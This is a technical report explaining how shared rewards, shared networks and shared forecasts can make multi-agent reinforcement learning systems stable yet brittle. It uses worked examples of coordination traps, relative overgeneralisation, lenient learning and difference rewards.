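# Shared reward and shared predictions as causes of fragility in multi-agent learning

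## What is shared, and why a stable system can still be brittle

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Typical agents are warehouse robots, units in a strategy game, or the controllers of neighbouring traffic lights. Engineers often have the agents share a team score, a neural network or a forecast. Sharing makes learning more efficient and coordination easier. It can also lead to collective behaviour that training keeps in place but a small change can break, sometimes for every agent at once.

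### How agents learn together

At each step, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the cooperative case as one in which the whole team receives a single reward at each step, which depends on the state of the environment and the actions of all the agents. This is called a shared reward, or team reward, and every agent is trained to increase it.

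In one of the simplest methods, independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, which is called exploration.

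The formula does not include the other agents, but the reward depends on them, so an agent learns about its own action by averaging over what its teammates did during training, as Amato explains. That average keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that in teams with a shared reward, each agent affects both the environment and the others' learning. The finished policy therefore fits the habits of the teammates the agent trained with.

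### Stable, robust, brittle

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff, so their interests don't conflict. An equilibrium is a set of behaviours from which no agent gains by changing alone. Amato describes a procedure that reaches an equilibrium by letting one agent learn while the rest stay fixed, then another, until no agent can improve. Because only one agent changes at a time, two agents may stay where they are even if both would do better by switching together.

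Many games have several equilibria, and even learning that is sure to converge may converge to any of them, as *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) points out. Which one it reaches depends partly on where it starts. The basin of attraction of a collective state is the set of starting points from which learning converges to that state.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) calculates such a basin for a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two agents choose between a joint venture that pays well if both take part and a safer option. Learning ends in the joint venture only if both agents start out choosing it with a probability of at least two thirds. If starting points were spread evenly, one in nine would meet this condition (a calculation added here). Agents that start in this basin stay there as long as both explore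 little. If one of them explores beyond a certain threshold, both drift towards choosing almost at random, and that point lies in the basin of the safer option. Reducing exploration to zero afterwards does not bring them back, and both settle permanently on the safer option, with its lower payoff.

The size of a basin depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to defect. In a simplified model of the learners, the chance of ending in one particular equilibrium is between 1/16 and 3/4 for a certain range of discount factors, and depends partly on the learning rate. Neither of these games has a fully common payoff, but common-payoff games with several equilibria also have basins.

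A state is stable if learning returns the system to it after a small change in the agents' behaviour. A system is robust if its performance stays acceptable under a specified disturbance, such as a failed agent or a wrong forecast. The disturbance must be specified because a team may cope well with a failed agent but badly with a wrong forecast. A system is brittle if it is stable under training conditions but loses much of its performance under a small disturbance that was absent from training.

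Stability concerns where learning goes, while robustness concerns how well the system works when something is off. A training curve that flattens out is evidence only of stability. It may not even be evidence of good performance, because *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* gives a condition under which agents that never settle can collect more total payoff than they would at the equilibrium.

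### A team in which everyone must comply

A small example shows the difference between the two properties. Its figures are calculated for illustration, not measured from any system. Suppose N agents must each carry out one step of a procedure, and the team receives a reward of 1 if all comply and 0 otherwise. If each of the others complies with probability p, an agent that complies has an expected reward of p^(N − 1), and an agent that does not comply has an expected reward of 0. Complying is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Learning pushes every agent towards compliance and back to it after a lapse, so full compliance is stable, and its basin includes nearly every starting point. The exception is a team in which nobody ever complies, because one agent gains nothing by complying alone.

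Suppose training ran without errors, but in use each agent errs independently 1% of the time. A team of 10 succeeds in 90% of its trials (0.99^10), and a team of 100 in 37%. Each agent in the larger team is as reliable as those in the smaller one, and none has a better policy available, because complying still earns more reward than not complying. More training on the same reward therefore does not change the success rate.

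Two other changes would raise the team's success rate. One is to make each agent more reliable. A team of 100 would succeed in 90% of trials if each agent erred only about once in 950. The other is to make the task more forgiving. If the team of 100 still succeeded with up to five errors, its success rate would be 99.9% at the original error rate. The fragility therefore comes partly from the number of agents and partly from the payoff rule, which turns any single error into a failure of the whole team.

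A permanent fault is worse. If one agent stops working, success falls to zero at either team size. The reward is then zero whatever the remaining agents do, so if learning continues, they lose the incentive to comply that made the state stable.

Except in the last case, these figures rely on the assumption that the agents err independently. The calculation is different for errors with a common cause, where a single fault makes several agents fail together.

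### What agents can share, and why designers share it

A bonus that depends on a whole shop's sales is an everyday shared reward. It aligns aims, because no shop assistant can raise the bonus by taking a customer from a colleague if the shop sells no more as a result. People on such a team still have private preferences, but designers can give AI agents exactly the same goal, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes. The paper also explains why one owner would use several agents. Parts of the task may have to happen in different places at the same time, the problem may be intractable for a single controller, or the owner may want other agents to carry on if one fails. The difficulty for a single controller grows fast with the number of agents, since ten agents with five actions each already have almost ten million joint actions.

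Drivers share a convention about which side of the road to use, and either side works as long as everyone picks the same one. Agents cannot always work out such a choice separately. Amato describes a case with two agents in which both actions have equal value in each agent's own table, but the team does well only if the actions match. Agents that learn together can settle on matching actions and then coordinate without communicating.

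The convention then works only with partners who share it. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different rules for making way for emergency vehicles: one yielded to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters created the mismatch deliberately and ran few trials, so the result is evidence of how much a mismatch can disrupt coordination, but little evidence of how often one would arise in practice.

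In parameter sharing, one neural network chooses the actions of many agents, as when every van in a delivery fleet runs a copy of the same driving software. Its great advantage is that it needs less data, because what one van learns at a difficult junction is available to every van. In one common method that Amato describes, the agents share one network for choosing actions and another for estimating value, and both learn from all the agents' experience.

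*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that sharing improves scalability and lets agents learn more from each piece of experience, but finds that cooperation can collapse as agents explore more. This happens because one network has to learn from the conflicting signals of agents in different situations. The network then settles into a stable state in which it barely distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The paper attributes this to interference between the agents' signals, not to a failure of optimisation, which makes it an example of a system that is stable but performs poorly.

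Finally, agents can share a signal, which is a forecast, estimate or report that all of them receive in the same form and act on, such as a traffic bulletin heard by many commuters. Producing one good forecast takes less work than producing many, and sharing it can help agents coordinate. A traffic light, for example, prevents collisions because drivers on both roads act on the same device. But if a traffic bulletin recommends a side road, many of its listeners may turn onto that road at the same time.

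Real systems combine these forms of sharing. The agents in a fleet can share a network, a reward and a demand forecast, and engineers may find it hard to tell which of the three caused a failure.

### How the concern entered AI research

AI safety research long concentrated on single systems, particularly those that optimise a flawed measure of what their designers want. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extended this work to groups. He defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some circumstances behaves in ways that harm its own results because of what other agents do, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

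Some of Manheim's five types of failure involve an opponent, but two can arise between agents with compatible aims. In accidental steering, agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Manheim models collaborating agents that each raise their own quantity and cannot see the others'. The goal improves with the total up to a threshold and collapses beyond it. As an invented example, suppose ten agents each have a quantity of 10, and the goal equals the total up to a threshold of 100 and minus the total beyond it. If every agent raises its quantity by 1%, a slight improvement by its own measure, the total becomes 101 and the goal drops from 100 to −101.

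In a coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then spend their remaining money on using it. As an illustration, suppose two agents have 10 units of money each. If both bid 4, each gets half of the resource and has 6 units left. If both bid 1, each still gets half but has 9 left. This waste can occur even when the agents' reward functions are identical. Manheim adds that bad equilibria can be stable and hard to escape, even for agents that share goals. These deliberately simple models show that such failures are possible, but they don't measure how common they are. Manheim judged the failures seen by 2019 to be minimally disruptive.

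Hammond and colleagues later produced a much broader taxonomy for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. They sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure between agents with the same goal, conflict is failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as between competing sellers. They name Manheim's paper as the most similar earlier work but argue that excessive optimisation does not account for every risk. They also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, though perhaps not where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources.

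Better communication would not by itself remove correlated failure, in which agents fail on the same occasions more often than they would if their failures were independent. Hammond and colleagues trace it to the small number of large models on which many AI agents run. Agents built on the same model can inherit the same weaknesses, security holes and biases, and overlap in training data may extend the problem to agents built on different models. Testing one agent in isolation can miss this problem. One of their reasons for using several agents is that some can succeed where another fails, but this protection depends on how independent the agents' failures are, which the taxonomy does not estimate.

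## How a shared reward can hold a team in a poor state

Several components of an AI service may each adjust their own settings to raise the same final score, without knowing what the others have changed. *Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2026) studies the simplest version of this situation. In each round, every player picks one option, called an arm, and the combination of arms determines a reward between 0 and 1 that all players receive. A player knows only which arm it picked and what the reward was, and doesn't know whether other players exist.

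### How separate learners climb one hill

Each player keeps a number for every arm, called a preference, which starts at zero. A formula called the softmax turns preferences into probabilities. The probability π of an arm is e raised to its preference, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the player's arms, so equal preferences give equal probabilities. After each round the player corrects its preferences:

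chosen arm: add step size × reward × (1 − π)

every other arm: subtract step size × reward × π

A round that pays nothing changes nothing, while a round that pays well makes the chosen arm more likely next time.

Any single correction is noisy, because the reward depends on what the other players happened to do. The average correction for an arm is simpler:

step size × π × (Q − J)

Q is the average reward when this player picks the arm and the other players keep their current habits, and J is the team's average reward. Arms with Q above J therefore gain, and the rest lose.

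Li and colleagues prove that π × (Q − J) equals the slope of J, the rate at which the team's average reward rises as that preference rises. The players' corrections together move the team uphill on a single surface whose height is J, although no player knows the surface or sees what the others do. This is a benefit of sharing the reward. With separate rewards, each player would climb its own surface, and a step that raised one player's reward could lower another's.

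They next show that the team must reach a point where the shared reward is nearly flat. For N players with d arms in total, a suitable step size keeps the average squared steepness over T rounds below 2√(2dN/T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result holds for every table of rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the flat point has the highest reward, or even that the players settle on particular arms.

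A team can settle on a worse outcome than the best available because each slope measures the effect of one agent changing alone, and no slope measures the gain from switching together. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents earn 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If an agent's partner chooses a with probability q, the agent's slope towards a is 3q − 1, which is negative when q is below 1/3. If both agents start with a probability of choosing a below 1/3, they therefore move towards b and stay there. They share a goal and have full information, so they get stuck only because they choose separately. A single controller choosing both actions would avoid this, because shifting probability to the best pair always raises its average reward.

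A second example in the same paper shows that a zero slope does not guarantee the highest reward. An agent controls a system whose state it cannot see, and it earns 2/3 by choosing each of its two actions half the time. The slope of the reward is zero there, although choosing one action a quarter of the time and the other three quarters would earn 10/13. No mixture of the two actions earns less than 2/3 (a calculation added here). The agent can therefore rest at this point, but after even a slight change in the mixture, learning would move it further away.

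### A trap at the usual starting point

Agents in the 2-and-1 game avoid the trap if they start by choosing at random, because 1/2 is above 1/3. Li and colleagues construct a game in which a random start leads into the trap. Two players have three arms each and receive these rewards:

| | Player 2 picks arm 0 | Player 2 picks arm 1 | Player 2 picks arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks arm 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
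| Player 1 picks arm 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Player 1 picks arm 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the partner picks arm 2. Arm 2 then pays q on average, while arm 0 or arm 1 pays 0.9 × (1 − q). The advantage of arm 2 is

q − 0.9(1 − q) = 1.9q − 0.9

which is zero at q = 9/19, or about 0.47. With equal preferences q starts at 1/3, where arm 2 pays 0.33 and each of the other arms pays 0.6. Both players therefore move away from arm 2. Each move lowers q for the partner, which makes arm 2 look worse still. Once both probabilities are below 9/19, the average correction can only reduce them, and they fall towards zero. The fall slows as the players try arm 2 less often, but it never reverses.

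Meanwhile, the team's average reward rises from 0.51 to 0.9 (calculated for this report). An engineer watching the training curve would see the reward rise steadily and then level off, with no sign that a reward of 1 was possible.

Real corrections are random, so a lucky streak could carry the players over the threshold. Li and colleagues prove that if the step size in round t is α/(t + 1) and α is small enough, the players still end in the trap with a probability of at least one half. They don't calculate how small α must be. As α shrinks further, their lower bound on this probability approaches one, because smaller steps average out the luck that might have helped the players escape.

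Their simulations used a constant step size instead. After 1,500 rounds, the separate learners were 0.104 below the best reward and chose the best pair with a probability of about five in a million. A single learner that controlled both choices was 0.027 below the best reward and chose the best pair 74% of the time. Each figure comes from only four runs, but the gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

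In another test, the players subtracted a running average from each reward, a standard way to make learning less erratic. This more than halved the remaining shortfall on a task without traps, from 0.013 to 0.005, but barely changed it in the trap, where it was 0.092 without the adjustment and 0.096 with it. Subtracting an average makes the corrections less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, which leads into the trap.

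A large share of starting points also lead to the trap. Li and colleagues tried a grid of initial preferences and varied the lower reward. Teams ended in the trap from 57.5% of starting points when that reward was 0.6, and from 64.4% when it was 0.95. These shares depend on the range of the grid. More generally, any entry in a two-player reward table that is higher than every other entry in its row and column, but lower than the table's best entry, attracts teams that start near it.

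Traps may be less common and less harmful in other games. When Li and colleagues filled small tables with random rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall after 2,000 rounds was between 0.04 and 0.07, depending on the size of the table. Some of that shortfall may be due to unfinished learning. Random tables are a poor guide to designed tasks, though, because designers often reward agents for matching each other's choices.

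### Larger teams and smaller rewards

In the worked example, the team loses only a tenth of the best reward. The following derivation, added for this report, shows that a larger team can lose far more. Suppose N players each have the same three arms. The team earns 1 if everyone picks arm 2, b if no one does, and nothing otherwise.

For any one player, arm 2 pays only if the other N − 1 players all pick it, so its average reward is q^(N − 1). Arm 0 or arm 1 pays b × (1 − q)^(N − 1). At the random start, q is 1/3, and the lower-paying arms look better if

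b × (2/3)^(N − 1) > (1/3)^(N − 1)

which simplifies to b > 1/2^(N − 1). As q falls, the left side of the comparison grows and the right side shrinks, so the average correction never turns back.

| Players | The random start leads to the trap if b exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

A team of ten would thus move towards a state worth 0.01 even though another state is worth 1. It would move slowly because, at first, fewer than 2% of rounds would give any reward. For two players, the condition matches one that Li and colleagues prove and extend to random corrections. For larger teams, the calculation covers only the average direction of learning.

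The 2 in the condition is the number of arms that lead to the lower reward. With m such arms, the condition becomes b > 1/m^(N − 1). With only one such arm, b would have to exceed 1, so the random start would never lead to the trap. The players fall into the trap because there are more ways to choose the mediocre outcome than the best one. Giving agents extra, nearly identical versions of a mediocre option could therefore change which outcome they reach.

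### When the better choice punishes mistakes

A good choice can also look bad if failing to coordinate on it brings a large penalty. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. They receive a reward of 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. They receive a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third, and a reward of 0 for any other combination.

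Suppose the penalty is −100. Against a partner that explores at random, the first action earns an average of −30 and the second earns 0.67. The agents soon avoid the first and third actions and settle on the second, which reinforces their low estimates of the other two. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, a larger penalty made the agents less likely to reach one of the outcomes worth 10. These agents could see each other's actions and learned the value of every combination, but they could still settle on the second action because they judged their own actions by what the partner had been doing.

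This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as occurring when agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better against arbitrary choices by the other agents. They note that this can happen even when agents choose their actions with a lot of randomness. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows that the problem also affects gradient-based methods with continuous actions.

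A milder penalty can also hold a team in a poor state. In a game from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents each have three actions. They earn 3 if both choose action A and lose 6 if only one does. A is the better choice only if the partner picks it at least 2/5 of the time. A partner choosing at random picks it 1/3 of the time, so A is then the worse choice.

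A team whose agents sometimes err can do better by aiming for the equilibrium with the lower reward. Suppose agents in the penalty game have finished learning, but each one errs 10% of the time and then picks one of its other two actions at random. By this report's own calculation, a team that aims for the outcome worth 10 gets an average reward of −0.87, while a team that aims for the outcome worth 2 gets 1.17. If each agent errs only 5% of the time, aiming for 10 is better, with an average reward of 4.28 compared with 1.69.

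Game theorists describe the same tension with the terms payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives everyone a higher payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, it is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner that is equally likely to choose either one. If the agents in such a game also share a common payoff, the same equilibrium is always both (this is the report's own argument). When matching on A gives a higher payoff than matching on B, and a mismatch gives the same payoff whichever agent chose A, then A is also the better reply to a partner that chooses at random. The two criteria can conflict only if the game has a third action, as in the games above, or if the agents' rewards differ.

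The stag hunt is an example of the second kind. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each agent earns 5 if both hunt the stag, a lone hunter loses 5, and an agent that chooses the safer option always earns 2. Hunting earns more on average only if the partner hunts more than 70% of the time, so agents that start at random end up choosing the safer option. Sharing the reward would help the agents avoid this trap, though in other games it can create one. If the two agents pooled their rewards, a lone hunter would no longer bear the whole loss, the threshold would drop to 35%, and agents that start at random would end up hunting the stag (this calculation is not from the paper).

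Ganguly and colleagues focus mainly on the noise that learning agents create for each other. Near the 70% threshold, hunting and the safer option earn about the same on average, but a hunter's reward jumps between 5 and −5. A few unlucky rounds can make an agent hunt less, which lowers the partner's reward from hunting, and both may end up choosing the safer option. They claim that this makes ordinary learners collapse irreversibly, but their evidence is weak. In their main experiment, the partner used a new random strategy at each step instead of learning. In another experiment, ordinary learners still hunted more than 90% of the time when 40% noise affected their partner.

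The same paper's argument about caution is more convincing. An engineer might try to protect agents by making them dislike variable rewards, but only hunting has a variable reward, so this makes hunting less attractive. If agents subtracted half a standard deviation from the average reward of each action, the threshold in this game would rise from 70% to about 87% (this report's calculation).

Ganguly and colleagues propose that agents with an unpredictable partner should instead make smaller corrections after hunting. They report that this lowers the threshold to 58%, but their formula gives 68%. They also describe the same setting as risk-averse in one place and risk-seeking in another, so the experiments don't settle whether the proposal works.

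### Optimistic learners

If averages mislead agents, one remedy is to stop averaging. An optimistic learner judges an action by the best reward it has ever brought, on the assumption that low rewards were the partner's fault. Wei and Luke illustrate this with the following game:

| | Partner picks a | Partner picks b | Partner picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent picks b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
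| Agent picks c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

With a partner that acts at random, the average rewards are 3.3 for action a, 3.7 for b and 4.3 for c, so learners that judge actions by their average reward tend towards c. The highest rewards for the three actions are 10, 6 and 7, so optimistic learners, which judge actions by their highest reward, choose a.

Optimism fails when rewards are partly random. Suppose that when both agents picked c, they earned 14 half the time and nothing otherwise. The average would still be 7, but an optimistic learner would judge c by the 14 and prefer it to a. Wei and Luke therefore recommend lenient learning, in which agents start out optimistic and gradually shift to judging actions by their average reward. Early on, an agent ignores low rewards caused by its partner's poor choices. By the time it starts to count them, the partner should have improved.

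If the partner splits its other choices evenly, action a has the highest average reward in this game only when the partner picks it more than about 39% of the time. Agents that stop being lenient before they pass that point fall back to c, but random rewards can mislead them if they stay lenient for too long. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this dilemma in a simulation of two firefighters who must coordinate to put out a fire while civilians wander into their path. In one layout, where the firefighters could see each other at the decisive moment, even simple independent learners mostly found the better joint behaviour.

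Wei and Luke compared their lenient method with several others on a range of games and found that it ranked in the top group more often than any other method. They also describe earlier work in which lenient learners did well with other lenient learners but struggled with partners that used a different method. Forgiving low rewards caused by a partner's actions helps only if the partner is learning to make the same choice.

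Hysteretic learning is a compromise that uses a larger learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones. The bias may have to be strong, as a calculation for this report shows. Suppose that, in the worked example of Li and colleagues, the partner still chooses at random and the learner makes small corrections. Arm 2 then looks best only if good surprises count more than 13 times as much as bad ones. The same bias would lead the learner to make bad bets elsewhere. It would value a one-in-ten chance of earning 1 at 0.59, and so prefer it to a certain reward of 0.5.

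### Paying agents to stay unpredictable

Zhang and colleagues instead add an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages agents to keep their choices random. If the bonus is strong enough, the reward plus the bonus has a single peak, and they prove that their algorithm approaches it, up to errors from estimating values with limited information. However, that peak needn't be close to the best reward.

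Calculations made for this report show that the effect of the bonus depends on the game. In the 2-and-1 game, a bonus weight of 0.4 leaves a single peak, where each agent chooses the better action more than 99% of the time and the team earns 1.97 out of 2. In the three-arm game of Li and colleagues, a weight of 1 also leaves a single peak, but there each player picks the best arm only 24% of the time, less often than at the random start. Every other weight that leaves a single peak in this game also puts it on the wrong side.

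The bonus favours whatever works well with an unpredictable partner. Heavy exploration has a similar effect. In the previous section's stag hunt, it moved both agents into the basin of the safer option. Noisy independent learners tend to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists among the ways analogies between game theory and reinforcement learning fail.

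### Rewards that contain no traps

The remedies so far change how agents learn. Designers can also choose a reward without traps, and Li and colleagues identify two kinds of such rewards.

In the first, only one combination of arms earns a reward. Preferences then change only when every player has picked the right arm, so each change strengthens the right choice, but learning may be very slow. Eight players choosing at random between two arms each would find the rewarded combination about once in 256 rounds, and the largest step size that the proof allows is 1/8192. The previous section's team in which everyone must comply has a reward of this kind. It has no competing state to fall into, but it still isn't robust, because a single error ruins a trial.

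In the second kind, each player has an arm that is better than its other arms by at least a fixed margin, whatever the others do. A reward that averages the players' separate contributions has this property, and keeps it when small interactions between players are added. The property is harder to maintain as the team grows, because each player's share of the average shrinks while the interactions may not. Smaller shares also make free-riding easier.

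Li and colleagues apply this to an AI pipeline whose four modules respectively choose a prompt template, a way of retrieving documents, a tool and a method of checking the answer. Each module has three settings, with scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. The reward is the average score, minus 0.015 for each pair of neighbouring modules whose settings don't match. Switching one module from the middle setting to the best adds 0.15 to the average. Each module has two neighbours, so the switch adds at most 0.03 in mismatch penalties and always raises the reward. In simulations, the modules improved towards the best configuration although each received only the final score.

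The guarantee depends on the size of the mismatch penalty. If the penalty rose above 0.075, a module whose neighbours both used the middle setting would lose reward by switching alone, and a pipeline with all four modules on that setting would stay at 0.4 instead of reaching 1 (this report's calculation). Modules that started on random settings would still move towards the best one, because a mismatch would be equally likely with any setting they chose. A pipeline that engineers had already tuned to the middle setting would be stuck until they changed several modules at once.

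## What a single team score hides

The four pipeline modules in the previous section each received only the final score. They could improve using that score, but it didn't show how much each module had contributed, whether one was making up for another, or whether it measured what the engineers wanted. Agents trained on a team reward lack the same information, which can make a team slow to learn or easy to break.

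### An agent's own contribution

Suppose the team reward is the sum of N independent terms, one for each agent, and each term varies from round to round with variance σ². An agent that compares two actions sees only the sum, which has variance Nσ². After n trials of each action, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of √(2Nσ²/n). If the actions truly differ by d, this difference is twice its standard error when

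n = 8Nσ²/d²

The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to team size. In an illustrative calculation with σ = 1 and d = 0.5, an agent needs 32 trials of each action when working alone, 320 in a team of 10, and 3,200 in a team of 100. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change this comparison, because the noise comes from variation in the other agents' terms, not from their average.

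A difference reward removes much of this noise. It is the team score minus the score the team would have had if the agent had taken a fixed default action, such as doing nothing:

difference reward of agent i = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's action replaced by the default)

When the score G is a sum, the other agents' terms appear in both parts and cancel, so an agent needs about 32 trials regardless of team size.

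A difference reward also works when the agents' contributions overlap. Suppose three robots collect rock samples from sites worth 10, 6 and 4, and a second robot at a site adds nothing. The default action is to stay at base.

| | Team reward | Difference reward of A | Difference reward of B | Difference reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B visit the site worth 10, C the site worth 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
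| A moves to the site worth 4 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

In the first row, the team reward gives all three robots 16, although the team would have earned just as much without A. When A moves, its difference reward and the team's score both rise by 4. A's actions always change both by the same amount, because the part that is subtracted doesn't depend on what A does. Like the running average in the previous section, the subtracted part reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, so it doesn't remove traps.

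Like the team reward, a difference reward can discourage useful backups. If B never fails during training, A gains nothing by staying at B's site and would leave even for a site worth 0.5. If B later fails on one trip in ten, a backup there would be worth 1 per trip on average. Agents learn the value of a backup only if training includes the failures it guards against.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, tested difference rewards in a simulation where, every week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x × e^(−x/6), which is highest with six visitors. When all nights counted equally, the team earned the most, 13.2, if six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh. An even spread would have earned only 3.1 (a calculation added here).

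With the team reward, the agents reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. A third scheme, which divided each night's value equally among its visitors, did worst, and its results declined as the agents learned. These simulations favoured the difference reward because one week's choices had no direct effect on the next, and an agent could calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night.

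No formula gives the score a team of language models would get without a particular agent, so engineers have to run the team again without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* for a pair in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver then answers a mathematics problem. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. The paper proves that subtracting the Solver's score doesn't change the average direction of learning, and that it reduces the noise only if that score is a good enough baseline.

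The gains were small and mixed. With one training algorithm, all four models tested were 1.0 to 2.2 points more accurate on a set of 500 problems than they were with a shared reward, but each of these scores has a sampling error of about two points. With another algorithm, one model did 2.6 points worse. Results on a smaller set of competition problems ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The comparison also didn't adjust for the extra computation the method used.

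In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace a single message instead of removing an agent. They return to the point in a run where an agent wrote its message, insert an alternative and let the remaining agents finish. A message's credit is the average score of the runs that use it minus the average score of the runs that use the other alternatives. Everything before the message stays fixed, so only the later steps add noise. Their formula for this noise has no term for the number of agents, and the measured noise was within 10% of the formula in workflows of 2 to 10 steps. The method still takes more computation for a larger team, because each message needs its own re-runs.

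To test this credit, Chen and colleagues compared it with a ranking of the same messages based on 16 re-runs each. Credit computed from only four re-runs had a rank correlation of 0.69 with that ranking, close to the 0.73 between two separate 16-run rankings. A neural network trained to predict the credit reached only 0.29. When used to train a two-agent team, the method beat the stronger rival method by 8.28 points on the same 500 problems, averaged over five training runs. This is much better evidence than the small gains from removing the Thinker. However, the method works only if a record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next, so engineers can use it for a text conversation, which they can rewind, but not for a warehouse full of robots.

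Removing an agent and replacing its message measure different things. Suppose a Solver is right 80% of the time alone, 50% of the time after one message from the Thinker and 70% after another. Measured against the Solver alone, the messages get credit of −30 and −10 points, but the second is 20 points better than the first. Replacing the message helps the Thinker choose what to write, but only removing the Thinker shows that the team would do better without it.

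### Which agents do the work

An agent free-rides if it contributes little effort while receiving the team reward that others earn. With a purely shared reward, an agent gains nothing by being idle, but it may stay idle because it can't detect its own effect on the score. Free-riding can benefit an agent when its own effort also lowers its reward, for example by draining its battery. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model this case in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* by giving each agent the shared reward minus a penalty for its own action.

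In one example, two agents each choose whether to work. The shared reward is 1 if at least one works and 0 if neither does, and working subtracts 0.4 from an agent's own payoff. If only one works, that agent gets 0.6 and would get 0 by stopping, while the other gets 1 and would get 0.6 by starting. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The shared reward would also be 1 if both worked, so nobody can tell from the team score that only one does.

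A team with one worker and one free-rider fails more often than a team with two workers. If each working agent independently breaks down in 5% of rounds, the team with one worker succeeds in 95% of rounds and the team with two in 99.75% (this report's calculation). If the only worker stops for good, the team earns nothing until the free-rider learns to work. Changing partners can also leave a team with no worker. If either agent is equally likely to become the free-rider during training, this happens in a quarter of pairings between agents from two separate runs.

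Qu and colleagues try to prevent this by making agents cautious about their partners. Each agent maximises a risk-adjusted reward:

lowest value, over partner behaviours p, of [average reward against p + (1/τ) × distance of p from the partner's actual behaviour]

A risk-averse agent acts as if an imaginary adversary chose its partner's behaviour to harm it, but was penalised for moving far from what the partner really does. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the risk aversion τ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the agent just maximises its average reward. When τ is very large, the agent prepares for nearly the worst its partner might do.

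Suppose the partner in the example works 95% of the time. Free-riding then earns 0.95 on average, while working always earns 0.6. The risk-adjusted value of free-riding is 0.92 at τ = 1 but only 0.58 at τ = 5, so the more cautious agent prefers to work (these figures were calculated for this report). If the partner never failed to work, the adjustment would have no effect, because any behaviour that includes an action the partner never takes is infinitely far from the partner's own. Qu and colleagues also give agents a bonus for some randomness, which ensures that partners sometimes fail to work.

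In another example, caution can make both agents better off. Two robots push an object towards a target, and each robot's loss is half the square of the object's final distance from the target plus half the square of its own push. If the target is 1 unit away and neither robot is risk-averse, each pushes by a third of a unit and the object stops a third of a unit short. Each would lose less if both pushed by 0.4, but neither gains by pushing harder alone. Risk aversion makes each robot give more weight to missing the target, so both push harder. By this report's calculation, each robot's loss falls from 0.111 to 0.100 as the pushes rise to 0.4, then increases to 0.125 when the pushes reach 0.5 and the object reaches the target. Moderate caution therefore helps, but too much makes the robots spend more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

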